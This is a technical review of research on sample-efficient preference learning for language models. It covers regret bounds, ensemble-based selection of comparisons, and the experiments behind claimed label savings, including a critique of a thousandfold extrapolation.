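Optimism also produces logarithmic regret only after an early phase. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied K unrelated responses with noisy numerical scores. They proved that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as (K/β) × log T. While T is below roughly K/β², worst-case regret grows like √(KT), as it would without a penalty. With 1,000 unrelated responses, this early phase lasts about 100,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 2.5 million at β = 0.02. Responses from a language model are related, so a reward model that generalises well should need fewer rounds.

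### Other penalties

KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function f of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over the reference model's responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to much of this family with two algorithms. One adds an optimism bonus and has logarithmic regret. The other samples responses whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed slightly, and its policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/T once T is large.

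The second algorithm helps explain why passive sampling does well under a KL penalty. With this penalty, the policy depends exponentially on the reward, and the slope of an exponential is proportional to its value. The responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to errors in the reward are therefore the ones the policy gives most often, so the sensitivity rule reduces to sampling from the policy itself. The algorithm still mixes in pairs that lean toward higher and lower estimated rewards, in case the first estimates are badly wrong.

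The theorems do not cover greedy sampling, which appears only as a baseline in simulations with ten responses, where it was competitive. They also exclude some penalties, including total variation and plain chi-squared, under which the best policy may give some responses zero probability. Sampling from such a policy can never reveal a mistake about those responses.

### Getting only the top response right

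Regret in all these theorems depends on the whole policy, including how often it gives its second- and third-best responses. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that this makes greedy methods look slower than they are. Many applications use a reward model only to pick the best response, so the exact probabilities of the others don't matter.

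Kang therefore measures temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks first instead of the truly best one. The system still collects labels by sampling from the ordinary random policy. Under Kang's assumptions, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons sampled from the reference model, the expected regret falls exponentially with n.

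The proof assumes that the best response always beats the second-best by at least some fixed margin. A reward model that ranks the wrong response first must then predict raters' choices measurably worse than the true reward model does. The chance that such a model still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the expected losses over all rounds add up to a finite total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1.

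Kang tested this in a setting like Wu and colleagues', with six responses that the reference model gives equally often. In 50 runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the loss from choosing the top-ranked response fell almost to zero well before round 100. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than one proportional to 1/n.

The margin assumption is demanding, though. Kang searched through randomly generated problems for one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, and the first 46 problems failed. The assumption is even harder to satisfy for long texts, because the best answer usually has paraphrases that are almost exactly as good. Kang replies that people cannot reliably distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards, so the assumption should apply to responses that differ meaningfully. This is reasonable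 if the system treats paraphrases as one response, but the theorem as stated does not group them.

The margin must also hold for every reward function the learner considers, as well as for the true one. This rules out most flexible reward models. If a network's weights can change gradually from a setting that ranks A first to one that ranks B first, some setting along the way must tie two responses for first place, which leaves no margin. Reward functions that can all be changed gradually into one another therefore satisfy the assumption only if they already agree on the best response, in which case the learner has nothing left to learn. The assumption fits a short list of clearly different reward functions much better. Kang acknowledges that it fails for the reward models in the simulation, which include one that scores every response equally.

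Kang also looks for the best response only within the reference model's support, which is roughly the set of responses it gives a probability above zero. Formally this excludes little, since a language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability. The support can therefore include a good response with a probability of one in a billion, about which labels on ordinary samples would carry almost no information. In such a case, the upper bound on total regret is finite but enormous. For pairwise comparisons it grows like exp(8B/β), where B is the largest distance of any reward from the reference model's average. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this exponential is about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

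Even if a reward model ranks the best response first, a system may struggle to find that response. Nobody can score every possible text, so in practice a system ranks a limited number of samples, and the best response has to be among them. In the earlier example, where the rare response had a probability of 0.01, the best policy at β = 1 still produced it only about 3 per cent of the time. A reward model could rank that response first, with no temperature-zero regret, even though the language model seldom wrote it.

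### When each theorem applies

The positive results share some conditions. The true reward function must be among the candidates, rewards must have a known limit, and the learner must find the candidate that fits the labels best. The reference model and β must also stay fixed throughout. The remaining conditions differ:

| Result | What it establishes | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Online DPO can miss the good response for about exp(1/(8β)) rounds | β below 0.087; a reference model that almost never gives the good response; a learner that keeps the reference model when candidates tie |
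| Wu and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues, greedy sampling | Regret grows logarithmically, or nearly so, with T | Enough rounds to outweigh a factor of about exp(2/β) |
| Zhao and colleagues, optimism | Regret grows with log T, without that factor | Numerical scores, a moderate eluder dimension and a bonus that the system can calculate |
| Kang, greedy sampling | Total loss from the top-ranked response stays finite | A margin for every candidate reward function |

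With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 is slightly too large for Xie and colleagues' negative result to apply and far too small for the greedy bound to be informative with any realistic number of labels. At such settings, whether sampling from the model is enough depends on how often the reference model gives good responses and how well the reward model generalises from common responses to rare ones. None of these theorems measures either for a real language model.

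## How can a system pick the comparisons that would teach it most?

A directed system looks for a pair of responses whose label is likely to correct its reward model, so it must estimate where the reward model could be wrong because of too little data.

### Heads that disagree where labels are missing

An epistemic neural network outputs a range of plausible rewards for a response instead of a single one. Developers usually build it on top of an existing language model. The language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Several small networks, called heads, then each turn the embedding into a score. Dwaracherla and colleagues put ten heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and left the language model's weights fixed. Adding heads improved the results up to about ten heads and made little difference after that. Extra heads add little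 computation because the language model processes each response only once. Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble of 100, which added less than 5 per cent to the size of a model with nine billion parameters.

The heads' scores should be similar where there are labels and differ where there are none, but heads trained on the same labels may end up giving similar scores everywhere. To prevent this, Dwaracherla and colleagues penalised each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. Asghari and colleagues instead gave each head a prior network, a second small network with fixed random weights, and added its output to the head's.

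Suppose the labels imply that response A should score one point more than response B. If one head's prior network puts A ahead by 0.8, its trained part learns to add 0.2, and if another head's prior network puts A behind by 0.5, its trained part learns to add 1.5. Both heads then give the one-point difference. For responses unlike any that raters have compared, training has not taught the heads to offset their random prior networks, so their scores remain far apart.

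This method can miss informative comparisons because all the heads use the same embedding. If the language model gives two responses nearly identical embeddings, every head will give them nearly the same score. The ensemble then shows almost no disagreement, even if raters would strongly prefer one of the two.

Single predictions can't show whether an ensemble measures uncertainty well, because two heads that predict 90 and 10 per cent average to the same 50 per cent as a true toss-up. But if one of the heads is right, two raters judging the same pair will agree 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a toss-up. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore tested predictions of several related labels at once. After 40,000 labels, their ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as a single network did, but was much better at predicting labels jointly.

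### Measuring disagreement about a pair

Let p₁, …, p_K be the probabilities that K heads give to a rater preferring A to B, and let p̄ be their average. The variance of the predicted choice probability is

V(A, B) = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_K − p̄)²] / K.

For example, suppose four heads put A ahead of B by 2, 1, 0 and −1 points. The Bradley-Terry model turns these differences into probabilities of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, with an average of 0.60. The variance is

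(0.082 + 0.018 + 0.009 + 0.106) / 4 = 0.054.

Some systems divide by K − 1 instead, which gives 0.072 but ranks pairs in the same order. The label's total variance is 0.24, so the other 0.19 is noise.

Whichever response the rater picks, the label brings these heads closer together. If the rater picks A, training raises each head's score difference in proportion to the probability that the head gave to B, which is 0.73 for the fourth head but only 0.12 for the first. If the rater picks B, training lowers the first head's score difference the most.

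The variance measures the spread of the probabilities, not of the score differences. Suppose the heads score the first response of another pair 6, 5, 4 and 3 points higher than the second. These differences are as spread out as before, but the probabilities all lie between 0.95 and 1, so the variance is only 0.0003. Every head predicts the same winner, and a label would almost certainly match that prediction.

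### Four rules for choosing a pair

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules for choosing two responses from a sampled set. To see how the rules differ, suppose the language model has written five responses and an ensemble of four heads has given them the following invented scores.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
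| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| D | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| E | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Passive exploration ignores the scores, so each of the ten possible pairs is equally likely.

Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model without a measure of uncertainty. It gives each response a weight of exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and τ is a temperature. It then draws two different responses in proportion to their weights. A very high temperature makes this the same as passive exploration, while a low one nearly always selects the two highest-scoring responses. With the average scores and τ = 0.1, raters would almost always compare A with B. That label would do little to settle any disagreement among the four heads, because they all already score A exactly one point above B.

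Infomax computes the variance V for every pair and sends raters the pair with the largest V. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, but each head scores each response only once. In the table, the pair D and E has the largest variance, at 0.145, followed by B and C at 0.099 and A and C at 0.082.

Double Thompson sampling takes its name from a 1933 method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. The rule draws a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then does the same again to get a second response. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the second draw up to 30 times, then chooses at random if they still match. Heads 1, 2 and 3 score A highest and head 4 scores C highest, so raters almost always compare A with C, and their label gives direct evidence about which response is best.

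### The 2024 experiment

In each round of the experiment, the system received 32 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, one of the rules chose a pair, and the simulated rater labelled it. This rater was built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model, and matched about 75 per cent of people's choices in test data. After each round, the system updated its own reward model using at most the latest 3,200 labels.

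The language model never changed, so Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress by testing how well the trained reward model chose among its responses. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the reward model picked the best one for each prompt. The simulated rater then compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average probability that the rater would prefer the picked response.

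Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. It matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000 labels using about a tenth as many. The saving seemed to grow with the number of labels, though Dwaracherla and colleagues call their plots inconclusive on this. They speculate that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels, but that is a very long extrapolation from tens of thousands.

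Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high scores, did best at low temperatures. It still did far worse than double Thompson sampling, so the uncertainty estimates made a large difference. For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5 per cent of the time, but the system with Boltzmann exploration ended up predicting the opposite. With double Thompson sampling, the average prediction was also wrong at times, but the heads' predictions stayed spread out enough to include the right answer, and later labels corrected the average. This single example doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

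The set-up was favourable in two ways. The simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumed. The training and test responses also came from the same fixed language model, so there was no policy training that could lead to over-optimisation.

### When information does not improve the responses

Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because infomax continues to use labels on poor responses. From the table, for example, it selects D and E. Every head puts both well below A, so learning which is worse would not change the response that the system picks. A label on D and E can still be useful early on, because it may reveal a preference that applies to other responses, such as a preference for examples if D gives one and E does not. As the reward model learns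 such general preferences, the remaining disagreements about poor responses matter less.

How much a rule should favour good responses also depends on who sees them. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between collecting labels from users of a live product and paying raters for them. Users have to read both responses, so both should be good, but a poor response shown to a paid rater does no harm if the label improves the final model.

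They tested three rules on a model with about one billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, this time updating the model as labels arrived. The rule that chose comparisons only by uncertainty produced the worst responses during learning, and double Thompson sampling produced the best. But the uncertainty rule produced a better final model than double Thompson sampling did, and a mixture of the two ideas produced the best final model.

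The mixed rule picks its first response by Thompson sampling. It then picks the response whose comparison with the first has the largest variance V. In the table, the rule picks A first three-quarters of the time and pairs it with C. Otherwise it picks C first and pairs it with B. Raters therefore always see C, the response that might be better than A, and never compare D with E.

The two experiments differ on whether seeking uncertainty or double Thompson sampling gives the better final result. Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two similarly good responses, which produce only small updates when the policy learns directly from the pair. Dwaracherla and colleagues did not have this problem because they trained only a reward model. The uncertainty rules also differed slightly. Liu and colleagues measured the variance of score differences, so their rule would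 treat a pair with differences of 6, 5, 4 and 3 the same as one with differences of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Asghari and colleagues chose infomax for their 2026 system, where it may work better because the policy improves during training and produces fewer poor responses.

### Savings when the policy also learns

Liu and colleagues' full method, SEA, reached the same win rates as passive online DPO with a fifth to a half of the labels. It outperformed passive exploration on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and with three training objectives. In most of these tests, the simulated rater was a reward model that always chose the higher-scoring response. Real raters are less consistent, and learning curves became more erratic when a language model acted as the rater.

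Part of SEA's advantage comes from training the policy on pairs labelled by randomly chosen heads of the ensemble, in addition to those labelled by the rater. This makes the policy more likely to write responses that at least one head scores highly, which gives Thompson sampling better candidates. Liu and colleagues found that choosing pairs with the ensemble improved on passive sampling, and that training on the heads' labels improved results further. When they left the policy fixed, as in the 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, progress stopped once the reward model had converged.

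Information-directed sampling, another idea from bandit research, weighs what a query costs against what it reveals. A common version picks the query with the smallest value of

(expected loss in reward)² / information gained.

In the table, the highest score averages 3.25 across the heads, while A and C average 2.125, so choosing them has an expected loss of 1.125. With V as the measure of information, their ratio is about 15. For D and E, the expected loss is 5.25 and the ratio is about 190, so this rule would choose A and C even though D and E have the larger variance. Asghari and colleagues also call their method information-directed, but it maximises V without considering the loss.

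Qi and colleagues applied information-directed sampling to human feedback in 2025. Asghari and colleagues reviewed this and other earlier work, and put the reported savings at twofold to fivefold. Their review also includes the 2024 experiment, whose tenfold saving is outside that range.

### Choosing which prompts to ask about

A system can also choose among prompts. Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, chose the prompt and one response deliberately and drew the other response at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, object that a random response will usually lose, so the label provides little information. Their method chooses the prompt and both responses.

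It describes each response by a list of features, taken from a language model, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If z is the difference between the features of two responses, the uncertainty about the pair is

√(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), where M = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over all pairs labelled so far.

The matrix M records which differences the labels have covered, and λ is a small constant that makes it invertible. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and 99 labelled pairs have each differed by one unit in the first feature alone. Another pair with that same difference has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature alone has an uncertainty of 1. The method sends raters the prompt and pair with the highest uncertainty.

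Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two possible responses each. One feature separates the responses to every prompt except one, where the difference depends mostly on a second feature. With labels for T randomly chosen prompts, the learner misses this unusual prompt and then picks the wrong response to it with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For 500 labels and 10,000 prompts, that is at least 90 per cent. The uncertainty rule would choose the unusual prompt by the second label. However, the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. In this example, a learner that chooses prompts at random loses about 9.2 points of reward on the unusual prompt, but less than 0.001 points on average across all 10,000.

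In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, Das and colleagues used their method to choose 5 per cent of the available labels, and the resulting reward model was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 per cent. A policy based on 10 per cent of the labels, chosen the same way, also beat one based on a random 40 per cent in 60 per cent of comparisons. In a second experiment, with a two-billion-parameter model, the method again won 60 per cent of comparisons. They had deliberately filled that training set with pairs that were hard to tell apart, so the result probably overstates the benefit on ordinary data.

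### Large or small gaps in predicted reward

Another approach takes less compute and needs no ensemble. It chooses comparisons by the difference between the predicted rewards of the two responses. Researchers disagree about whether this difference should be large or small.

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose pairs for which the model predicts a large difference between the responses, reasoning that the label will produce a large correction if that confident prediction is wrong. With models of about 0.8 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the rater, this raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. On summaries, 256 selected labels gave the same win rate as 512 random ones, 56 per cent, though the standard errors were about one point.

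In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) obtain a human label only when the model's scores for the two responses are close. When the scores differ by more than 1.5 points, which corresponds to a predicted probability of at least 82 per cent that one response is preferred, the method trains on the model's own prediction instead. It used about 32,000 human labels, compared with 62,000 for ordinary DPO, and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.66 to 59.01.

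That gain depends on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The average across the other five fell from 62.0 to 61.7. When training relied more heavily on the model's own labels, with only 16,000 from humans, the score on school mathematics problems fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before any preference training. The results therefore support the claim that the method needs about half as many human labels on these benchmarks, but not that it generally improves on DPO.

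*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also treats near-ties as the most informative pairs and proves a bound on the number of labels its method needs. But near-ties include pairs on which raters are evenly split, where more labels do not help. A large predicted difference is an ambiguous guide too, since the confident prediction may be right.

Later tests found weaknesses in choosing large differences. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *ActiveDPO* that Muldrew and colleagues' rule did worse than random selection on the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. They suggest that the rule helps early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong, but later selects pairs the model already ranks correctly. Liu and colleagues also found a clear saving with their smallest model but almost none with their largest.

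ActiveDPO uses nearly the same uncertainty formula as Das and colleagues, but replaces the fixed features with gradients, which show how a label would change the model's weights. Uncertainty therefore depends on the model being trained, and no separate reward model is needed. In each round, the system generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and sends 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs to the rater. It updates the matrix M after each choice, before any labels arrive, to avoid choosing 50 near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) also addresses near-duplicates, by combining epistemic uncertainty with a measure of how varied the chosen prompts are.

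With the same number of labels, ActiveDPO generally produced higher rewards than random selection and the methods of Das and Muldrew. Lin and colleagues do not report what percentage of labels this would save. They also note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and very noisy data, so savings on small models may not carry over.

### A rule can only choose from what the model wrote

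Selection can't help with a response that never appears among the samples. If a response has probability ε, the chance that n samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the rare good responses in Xie and colleagues' example, this gives:

| Probability of the response | 2 samples | 16 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0019 (β = 0.02) | 0.4% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.0000037 (β = 0.01) | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 2,700 |

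If the model has a 0.0019 probability of generating a particular response, drawing sixteen samples per prompt cuts the average wait for it to 33 rounds, which may be enough. If the probability is 0.0000037, the system would need nearly 190,000 samples per prompt for an even chance of including the response at least once.

The rule must also select the rare response when it appears. Unlike best-and-worst selection, infomax can pick a response with a middling average score if the heads disagree about it. Double Thompson sampling can pick that response only if at least one head scores it above all the other responses.

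How often a rare response must be selected for comparison depends on whether the language model learns from the feedback. The model did not learn in the 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, so even a perfect reward model could choose a response of probability 0.0019 only when it appeared among the 100 samples, about 17 per cent of the time. If the model learns, a few labels in favour of the rare response can make it common in later rounds, so it only has to be selected a few times.

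Sampling settings can rule out some responses. Asghari and colleagues draw each token from the five most probable, so a response that contains a token outside those five at any step can never be a candidate.

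## How much did directed selection save in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Directed selection, which sent raters the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most, accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, because online training with randomly chosen pairs also beat offline RLHF. The system also updated its models after every batch of labels and used a modified training signal.

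### The four variants

The language model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It trained on about 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, was trained on human preference data and stood in for the human raters. Asghari and colleagues measured progress by the win rate, which is how often this simulated rater preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

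Three of the four variants followed the offline, periodic and online schedules, and the fourth was information-directed. At 20,000 labels, where the tenfold comparison is made, the periodic variant was still collecting responses from the starting model, while the online variant had made about 312 updates.

The information-directed variant followed the same schedule as the online variant. Both sampled sixteen responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and used one label per prompt. The online variant sent the rater a random pair, while the information-directed variant chose its pair by applying the infomax rule to the predictions of its 100 heads.

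### What an informative pair looks like

One prompt was to classify a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and celery as positive or negative, without giving reasons. The heads' predictions differed least for the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral.". A label on the first pair could only teach the reward model about wording, while a label on the second would show which reading of the comment the rater prefers, and perhaps whether "neutral" is acceptable when the prompt offers only two options.

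Another prompt included an article about Executive Order 6102, which restricted private ownership of gold in the United States in 1933, and asked for the main reason for the order. In the pair with the least disagreement, both responses gave the article's answer in nearly identical sentences. The responses in the pair with the most disagreement also gave that answer but supported it with substantially different reasoning, so a label would be evidence of which kind of explanation the rater prefers.

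Asghari and colleagues produced both examples with the reward model's initial weights, before collecting any labels. The heads were still random networks, so the rule mostly picked pairs of responses that the language model represented differently, and such responses often differ in content. After some training, the rule would pick other pairs.

### How labels change the policy

After each batch, the system updates the reward model and then the policy. Besides the 100 heads, the reward model has an ordinary output that gives each response a single score, the point estimate. The policy learns only from this score. The system uses the heads to choose which pairs the rater sees, but their disagreement doesn't change the policy's reward. Liu and colleagues' SEA, by contrast, also trains the policy on labels from individual heads.

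The policy update is a variation of REINFORCE, which makes a sampled response more likely if its training signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. For each labelled prompt, the system trains on the pair that the rater judged and on the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. It then takes 64 new prompts, samples sixteen responses to each, and trains on two pairs per prompt, the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. It uses every pair in both orders, so each response is compared with the other.

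The rater therefore judges only about one in four of the pairs that train the policy. The rest, including all the pairs from the second set of prompts, depend entirely on the reward model's scores. A well-chosen label can help the policy mainly by correcting scores on responses the rater never sees.

In online RLHF, performance often improves for part of training and then suddenly collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. As an illustration, suppose the reward model gives response A a 73 per cent chance of beating response B, and the signal is this chance minus one half. A's signal is then +0.23 and B's is −0.23. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to +0.28 and −0.18, so training would promote A more strongly than it suppressed B.

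It is not obvious why a constant should help. If the system trained on plain samples from the policy, the nudge would have no effect on average. Making one response more likely makes others less likely, because probabilities must add up to one, and over all samples these effects cancel:

Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇(1) = 0,

where ∇ is the direction in which a change in the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. But the system does not train on plain samples. It favours the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and it draws each token only from the five most probable. With this restriction, making sampled responses more likely takes probability away from the tokens outside the top five. The nudge may therefore work by stopping probability from leaking into text that the system never samples and so never corrects. This would explain the greater stability, but it would also make tokens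 outside the top five even less likely to be explored.

### How the tenfold saving divides

The online variant includes the nudge, so comparing it with the information-directed variant should show what directed selection adds. The two savings multiply to give the total. If the online variant needed 50,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000, online updating and the nudge would account for a fourfold saving, and directed selection for a further 2.5-fold. If it needed 100,000 labels, the savings would be twofold and fivefold.

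Asghari and colleagues plot a learning curve for each variant but quantify only the gap between offline and information-directed training. They say the other three variants did "much better" than offline RLHF. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the experiment, adds that periodic and plain online training helped but did not match information-directed training. These accounts show that directed selection did better than periodic and plain online training, but not by how much.

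The plotted curves would give only a rough estimate of the split, because as a learning curve flattens, a small error in reading the win rate produces a large error in the number of labels. For example, if the loss rate (100 per cent minus the win rate) falls in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of labels, going from a 70 to a 71 per cent win rate takes 40 per cent more labels. Misreading one curve by a single point could then make a 2.5-fold saving look as small as 1.8-fold or as large as 3.5-fold.

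SEA's twofold to fivefold saving is a rough guide to the effect of directed selection, because its baseline, passive online DPO, already updated online. A similar saving in the 2026 experiment would leave a factor of two to five for online updating and the nudge. This is plausible, but SEA used a different selection rule and also trained on its ensemble's own labels, so its result doesn't measure how much directed selection saved in the 2026 experiment.

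The tenfold saving that Dwaracherla and colleagues found in 2024 does not show how much directed selection saved in 2026 either. All of that saving came from choosing better comparisons, because the language model stayed fixed, whereas the 2026 figure includes the benefit of updating the policy. None of the four variants in 2026 used double Thompson sampling, which had outperformed infomax in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear whether infomax was the best rule for a policy that keeps learning.

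The two online variants also differed in their reward models. The information-directed variant calculated the point estimate with a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, while the other variants used a single linear layer on top of the language model. The larger network might have learned more from the same number of labels, even with random pairs. No variant combined this network with random selection, so part of the gap between the two online variants may come from the reward model rather than the choice of pairs.

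*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested how well disagreement in an ensemble identifies its mistakes. The ensemble consisted of five preference models, which predict directly which of two responses a rater will choose. It agreed with a simulated rater 92.0 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance, and 59.4 per cent of the time on the tenth with the highest. Its overall error rate was 24.3 per cent, so choosing from the highest-variance tenth would find a mistake about 1.7 times as often as choosing at random.

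That is a moderate advantage. If we draw at random one comparison that the ensemble got wrong and one that it got right, the wrong one has the higher variance 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A label's value also depends on how many other predictions it corrects, so a factor of 1.7 in finding errors does not translate directly into a 1.7-fold saving in labels. The 2026 Google DeepMind system also used 100 heads and could choose among 120 new pairs for every prompt.

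### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow with the number of labels. They project that their method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a thousandfold saving. To make this projection, they fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each of the two methods, where w is the win rate and n is the number of labels. At n = a, the win rate is 50 per cent, which means the model is no better than the one it started from. The exponent b determines how quickly the remaining losses disappear. With b = 0.1, ten times as many labels reduce the loss rate by about 21 per cent. With b = 0.218, they reduce it by about 40 per cent.

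Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match any number of labels under the directed method. If k is the directed method's exponent divided by the offline one's, then

matching offline labels = constant × (directed labels)^k.

The projection therefore depends on k as well as on the saving in the experiment. If 20,000 directed labels match 200,000 offline ones, and a million match a billion, then k must be log(5,000)/log(50), or about 2.18. The saving at n labels is 10 × (n/20,000)^(k−1), and even modest changes in k make a large difference:

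| k | Saving at 20,000 labels | Saving at 100,000 labels | Saving at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 22-fold | 71-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 50-fold | 500-fold |
| 2.18 | 10-fold | 67-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 10-fold | 112-fold | about 3,500-fold |

Every row is compatible with the same tenfold result. Only the shapes of the curves can distinguish the rows, and comparing those shapes requires extrapolating the offline curve from the 200,000 labels in the data to a billion, a factor of 5,000.

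The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. Offline RLHF may level off sooner, because extra labels cannot cover kinds of responses that the starting model never writes. No number of offline labels would then match the directed method, and the saving would be unlimited. But the directed method could also level off, for example once the policy has learned everything that the reward model can represent, and the last improvements could then take far more than a million labels. The thousandfold figure assumes that both fitted curves continue unchanged, which nobody has tested.

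### The simulated rater was also the judge

The same simulated rater produced both the labels and the win rates in the experiment. If this rater had a bias, such as one toward confident answers, a more efficient learner would pick it up sooner and its measured win rate would rise. The experiment therefore shows how quickly each method learned the simulator's preferences. Whether people would also prefer the results depends on how closely the simulator's preferences match theirs.

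*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a judge used in this way can mislead. The researchers trained small language models with online DPO and also tested them on seven standard benchmarks. When DeBERTa, a relatively weak model, provided the feedback, it often preferred the trained model's responses more than 90 per cent of the time, while benchmark accuracy could fall by over 10 points. The trade-offs were milder with stronger judges. A rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro should be much harder to exploit than DeBERTa, but a win rate from that rater alone cannot rule out the problem.

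Asghari and colleagues give an example whose answer is easy to check. A person who walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have covered 20 km more, and the prompt asks how far the person actually walked. The model trained with offline RLHF set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake, answering 33.33 km and concluding that none of the four options was correct. The model trained with the information-directed variant reasoned that the extra 4 km/h added 20 km in five hours, which gives the correct answer of 50 km. Asghari and colleagues chose their examples to be simple and extreme, so this one doesn't show how common such differences are.

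Human raters could change both the size of the saving and the quality of the final model. People disagree with one another, get tired and sometimes misread a response. It may also be easier for an ensemble to learn the preferences of another neural network than those of a varied group of people. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex. They suggest having an AI system help the rater, for example by explaining why one response is better, so that the rater can check the explanation.

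The experiment also used only one model size and only single responses, not longer conversations. A stronger starting model might write good responses so often that random pairs would be enough, or it might produce more unusual responses worth testing. Researchers outside Google can't repeat the experiment exactly because the simulated rater is based on a model whose weights Google has not released. If they used another rater, a different result might come from the rater rather than the method.

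### Later tests of related methods

No one appears to have published an independent replication as of early December 2026. The most similar later experiments tested other selection rules, mostly on smaller models, and had mixed results.

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from directed selection. Their method, which was much like Muldrew and colleagues' rule, first picked the prompts where the policy's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. They compared it with random selection on four models with up to seven billion parameters. Directed selection did not consistently improve the win rate, and each round took about twenty times as long. When a strong reward model judged Qwen3-1.7B's responses, both methods had win rates of around 50 to 60 per cent, with no significant difference between them.

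Oh and colleagues argue that a modern language model's own samples already provide informative comparisons, which leaves little for selection to improve. This could also apply to the Gemma experiment, but they did not test the infomax rule. Their rule has no ensemble, and the earlier results with Muldrew and colleagues' rule suggest that a large predicted difference often means the model is already right. Directed selection did help in one unstable case, when Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness. With two of the judges, random selection lowered the model's average benchmark score by about 10 to 12 points, mainly because some runs collapsed, while directed selection left the score almost unchanged.

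Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) report a more favourable result in *AERO*, which uses an ensemble to decide which prompts need a rater's label. Asghari and colleagues had named the choice of prompts as a possible next step. In AERO, the policy writes twenty responses to each prompt, and each head of the ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are widely spread, a simulated rater compares two of the responses. If most heads agree, the ensemble supplies the label. The system sets the threshold for each batch at the point that best separates high from low disagreement.

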